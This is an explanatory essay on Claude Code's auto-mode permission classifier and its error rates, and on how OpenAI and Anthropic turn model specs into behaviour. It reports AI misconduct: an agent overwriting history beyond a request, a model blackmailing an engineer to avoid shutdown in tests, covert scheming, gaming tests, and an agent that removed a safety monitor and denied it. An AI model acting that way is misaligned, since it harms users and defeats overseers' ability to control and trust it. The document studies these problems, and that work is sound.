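Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, by default required users to approve commands and file changes. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and that many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a classifier approves or rejects them instead.

Some hand-written rules still apply first, allowing actions that only read files and edits inside the project folder, which users can reverse. The classifier judges most other actions, including commands and web requests. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags actions, and a slower second stage rechecks them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a fixed rule returns the decision to the user.

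Anthropic's own tests of the March 2026 version gave these error rates:

| Test | Cases | Error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary use | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Action allowed | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Action allowed | 5.7% |

The 17% comes from only nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the job.

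In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers. By then, users were approving 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

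The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so adding their judgment to the classifier's would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. People are also more careful with some decisions than others. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of the requests for single actions.

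An outside test gave a much worse result. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were file edits, which never reach the classifier. The two results aren't directly comparable because the testers in Anthropic's study faced clearly dangerous commands. Together, they suggest that auto mode is much better at stopping obvious dangers than at working out what a vague request permits.

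Users' own permission rules were often weak too. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without their approval. Most of them had allowed every command of a very broad type, such as anything that runs Python, which lets the agent do almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad. A hand-written rule provides control only if it is narrow, and people who are tired of interruptions have a reason to write broad ones.

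Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending private code outside the company, which auto mode is never supposed to approve, even if the user asks. The classifier still has to recognize that an action belongs in this category. A gateway that blocks all uploads to unlisted addresses requires no such judgment, but it also blocks uploads the user wanted. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends users review the agent's actions themselves.

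## Rules and judgment in a model's own training

A permission rule outside the model can block a $250 refund whatever the model has learned. AI companies also write long documents about how the model itself should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The companies choose every word, but training converts the text into small changes to billions of weights, not into a program that runs as written. Nobody can tell from the weights how closely the model will follow a particular sentence.

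### From document to behavior

Developers can use such a document to make examples for the model to imitate. They can also have a second model score each of the model's answers against the document, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI graded answers much as a scorecard would. They broke the policy into short statements about an answer, such as "it apologizes briefly" or "it lectures the user." A grading model estimated how likely each statement was to be true, and a formula turned the estimates into points.

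Suppose a brief apology earns 1 point, a clear refusal earns 1 and a lecture loses 2. These weights are invented for illustration; the researchers fitted theirs to data. The grader gives one answer a 90% probability of containing an apology, 100% of refusing clearly and 5% of lecturing, so the answer scores 0.9 + 1 − 0.1 = 1.8 points. If the probability of lecturing were 90% instead, the score would be 0.1, so training favors refusals that don't lecture. On a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the model trained this way scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

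Later that year, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 models. They gave a model the safety policy and had it reason about the policy before answering. A second model, which could also read the policy, selected the best results. The researchers then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so it learned to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, again using a grader that could read the policy.

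Anthropic now has Claude produce much of its own training material. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Claude uses the constitution to write documents, conversations and answers, and to rank possible answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how they made one set of examples, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas:

1. The researchers divide the constitution into short sections.
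2. A model invents situations in which a user faces a hard choice, such as settling a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafts the user's message.
4. Claude revises the message, following guidance on quality.
5. Claude answers, with a temporary instruction to act in line with the constitution.
6. Claude rereads the exchange beside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it better.

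People wrote the constitution, but a model wrote nearly all of the next model's training data. If Claude misreads a section of it in the last step, the misreading becomes part of that data.

### Anthropic's case for judgment

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) compares clear rules with judgment applied case by case. Rules let people know in advance what a model should do, make violations easier to spot and make the model harder to manipulate. But the people who write rules can't foresee every situation, and a model that follows a rule rigidly may defeat the rule's purpose. Judgment can adapt to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate.

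The constitution relies mainly on judgment, partly because Anthropic considers Claude highly capable, like an experienced senior professional whom an employer would trust to work without a rigid checklist. Anthropic also worries that a model trained on a narrow rule may learn something broader from it. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't help the user, it might learn more generally to protect itself at the user's expense. OpenAI's goblins show that a habit can spread this way, since a reward for one personality changed the model's vocabulary in others.

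Anthropic still keeps a few fixed prohibitions, called hard constraints. One is that Claude should never give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, as Fortune (2026) reported. Askell and her colleagues want Claude to keep to these limits even when it can't immediately answer a clever argument for crossing one. They think fixed rules make the most sense when mistakes would be very harmful, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people would otherwise have a reason to try to persuade it to change its mind.

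### One message under a rule and under judgment

The rule about professional help can serve as an example. Suppose a user writes, "My dog died in March and I'm still not sleeping. Can you help me write something to read at his grave?"

Under the rule, the model writes the eulogy and adds that the user should consider seeing a counselor. A tester can check this by searching the answer for the recommendation. If the user is simply sad and wants a eulogy, the advice may seem cold.

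A model that relies on judgment has to decide what months of poor sleep mean. It may reasonably treat them as ordinary grief and write only the eulogy. If the user is seriously depressed, the model has missed a chance to help. A tester can't check whether the model was right by searching for a phrase, and two experts might disagree.

Suppose 10,000 people send similar messages and 200 of them need professional help. Suppose also that a model using its judgment recommends help to 90% of those who need it and 5% of those who don't. The table also includes a model that was trained to follow the rule but does so only 97% of the time.

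| | Needless recommendations | People in need who get none |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, always followed | 9,800 | 0 |
| Rule, followed 97% of the time | 9,506 | 6 |
| Judgment | 490 | 20 |

A perfectly followed rule prevents 20 misses but adds 9,310 needless recommendations, or about 466 for each miss prevented. If the model follows the rule 97% of the time, that ratio rises to 644. Many people would accept either ratio if a miss could lead to a death. But these figures don't include the effect of showing users the same sentence after every sad message. Some will stop reading it, as hospital staff may start to ignore alerts that are usually false.

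The comparison is much easier for a request to help with a bioweapon, because helping an attacker could kill thousands of people, which is far worse than making a biology student lose some time through a mistaken refusal.

### When it pays to decide in advance

Lawmakers face a similar choice. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers set a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, before anyone drives, while a court decides afterwards whether a driver broke a standard such as "don't drive at an excessive speed". Rules take more effort to write because lawmakers have to work out the right answer first, but standards take more effort to apply because drivers and courts have to work it out each time.

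Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the initial effort when the same situation comes up often. His reasoning fits into a short formula:

**break-even number of cases = cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case**

Suppose specialists spend $30,000 working out how a chatbot should answer one kind of question. Applying their rule costs 1 cent per conversation, while having the model reason from general principles and checking some of its answers costs 5 cents. The rule saves 4 cents per conversation, so it pays for itself after 750,000 conversations. A popular chatbot could get a common question that often in a few weeks, but a rule for a dispute that arises ten times a year would not recover the $30,000.

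OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues for writing specific policies even when a model could find the right behavior with enough research and thought, because the policies make that work unnecessary and reduce variation between similar requests.

Anthropic has hard constraints even for rare requests, such as help with a bioweapons attack, because the harm from a wrong decision matters more there than the effort of deciding case by case. Common requests suit a single rule only if people need roughly the same answer, which may not be true of the millions who write to chatbots about grief.

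### OpenAI's ranked instructions

OpenAI organizes the Model Spec around a chain of command, which determines whose instructions the model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from the Model Spec, and no one can override them in a conversation. Users can override a user-level principle with an explicit instruction, while context alone can be enough to override a guideline.

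*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives the example of a bot whose developer requires it to always answer with a single haiku. If a user asks for three romantic haiku to choose from, the bot should write only one, because the developer outranks the user. Similarly, a user who asks for a harsh comic roast should usually get it, because the policy against abuse has low authority, but a user who asks for help making a bomb should not get it.

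OpenAI doubts that more intelligent models will make a document like the Model Spec unnecessary. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would decide. But some detailed rules do become obsolete. The Model Spec once advised models to show their work before answering hard calculations, which newer models learn to do through reinforcement learning. In August 2026, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that didn't reason before answering.

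The latest version, published on October 29, 2026, leaves more to judgment. It has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The older *Model Spec* (2025) already contained a good example of the problem, in which a user tells an agent to "clean up my desktop" and the agent deletes all the files.

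OpenAI also limits this judgment. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction that he will regret it as a decision he has already made.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the chain of command essentially unchanged and considers the two versions similar in practice. He thinks the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when two values really conflict. This is a serious weakness if developers use such examples in training, because a model most needs examples for difficult cases.

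OpenAI and Anthropic both set a few fixed prohibitions and leave much else to discretion. OpenAI mostly lets developers and users decide the rest through their instructions, while Anthropic relies more on Claude to weigh the considerations. The contrast is only partial, because Anthropic ranks authorities too. The legal scholar Yuval Shany notes that Claude's constitution generally puts Anthropic's interests above those of users (University of Oxford, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*).

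### Whether the training carries over

Neither approach works unless models apply what they learned in training to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues' research at Anthropic tested this with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, took the harmful action 22% of the time on average. The researchers then gave it different kinds of additional training:

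| Additional training | Millions of tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with the harmful action avoided | 30 | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 | 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of good conduct helped surprisingly little until the answers also included good reasons. Examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice then achieved the same result as the best test-like examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. When the researchers left out the final step, in which Claude rewrites its answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

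The advice-trained model also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on cases similar to the test had mostly taught models to pass the test. Anthropic had used such cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very unlike the test, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who train on their own test therefore can no longer rely on it to detect dangerous behavior, and they don't remove much of the danger.

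Training models on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also worked, though none of these documents were written to resemble the test. In one experiment, it cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. But the models sometimes gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents.

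In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking a rule. In 26 tests unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the model recognizing more often that it was being tested.

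None of this guarantees that a new rule will carry over. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why the better methods worked. They also warn that their tests could miss harmful behavior in other situations.

### How closely models follow their specifications

OpenAI measures compliance with 596 short test conversations, each of which covers one clause of the Model Spec. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Model Spec, the conversation and a note on what counts as compliance, and gives the answer a score from 1 to 7. Only a 6 or 7 passes. Guo and Wolfe report these pass rates:

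| Model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Newer models generally do better, partly because OpenAI judged the older ones by rules it wrote after training them. GPT-5 Thinking may also have benefited from grading its own answers. Its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is about a dozen conversations, which could be chance. The conversations are simple and contain no attempts to trick the model. Every clause also counts equally, so a model could score 89% and fail on the clauses that matter most. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

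Outside researchers have also found gaps in compliance. In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents. The gaps were as large as 20%, even with each developer's own models as judges. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that outsiders can learn about adherence from models' behavior or from developers' processes, but that both kinds of evidence are significantly incomplete.

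Some failures begin in the documents that set out how a model should behave. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values. Twelve leading models differed widely from one another in their responses to more than 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as likely to frequently violate the company's Model Spec when they disagreed strongly with one another. Instructions in the spec can conflict. For example, the instruction to assume good intentions can conflict with a safety rule when a request has both innocent and dangerous uses.

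The AI judges in that study agreed only moderately about which answers complied. Developers use similar judges to grade answers during training, so if two careful readers can interpret a sentence differently, training may reinforce either interpretation.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and gives reasons why models miss it. Training may lag behind the latest text, it may accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI considers deliberative alignment helpful but incomplete. Anthropic likewise warns in the current online version of *Claude's Constitution* that Claude's behavior might not always match the document's ideals.

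Even clear rules can fail. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI can clarify the text about honesty, but it has to retrain and retest the model to find out whether the new wording worked. Anthropic's constitution prohibits help with bioweapons attacks in absolute terms, but the company still runs separate classifiers to catch the requests and answers that training misses.
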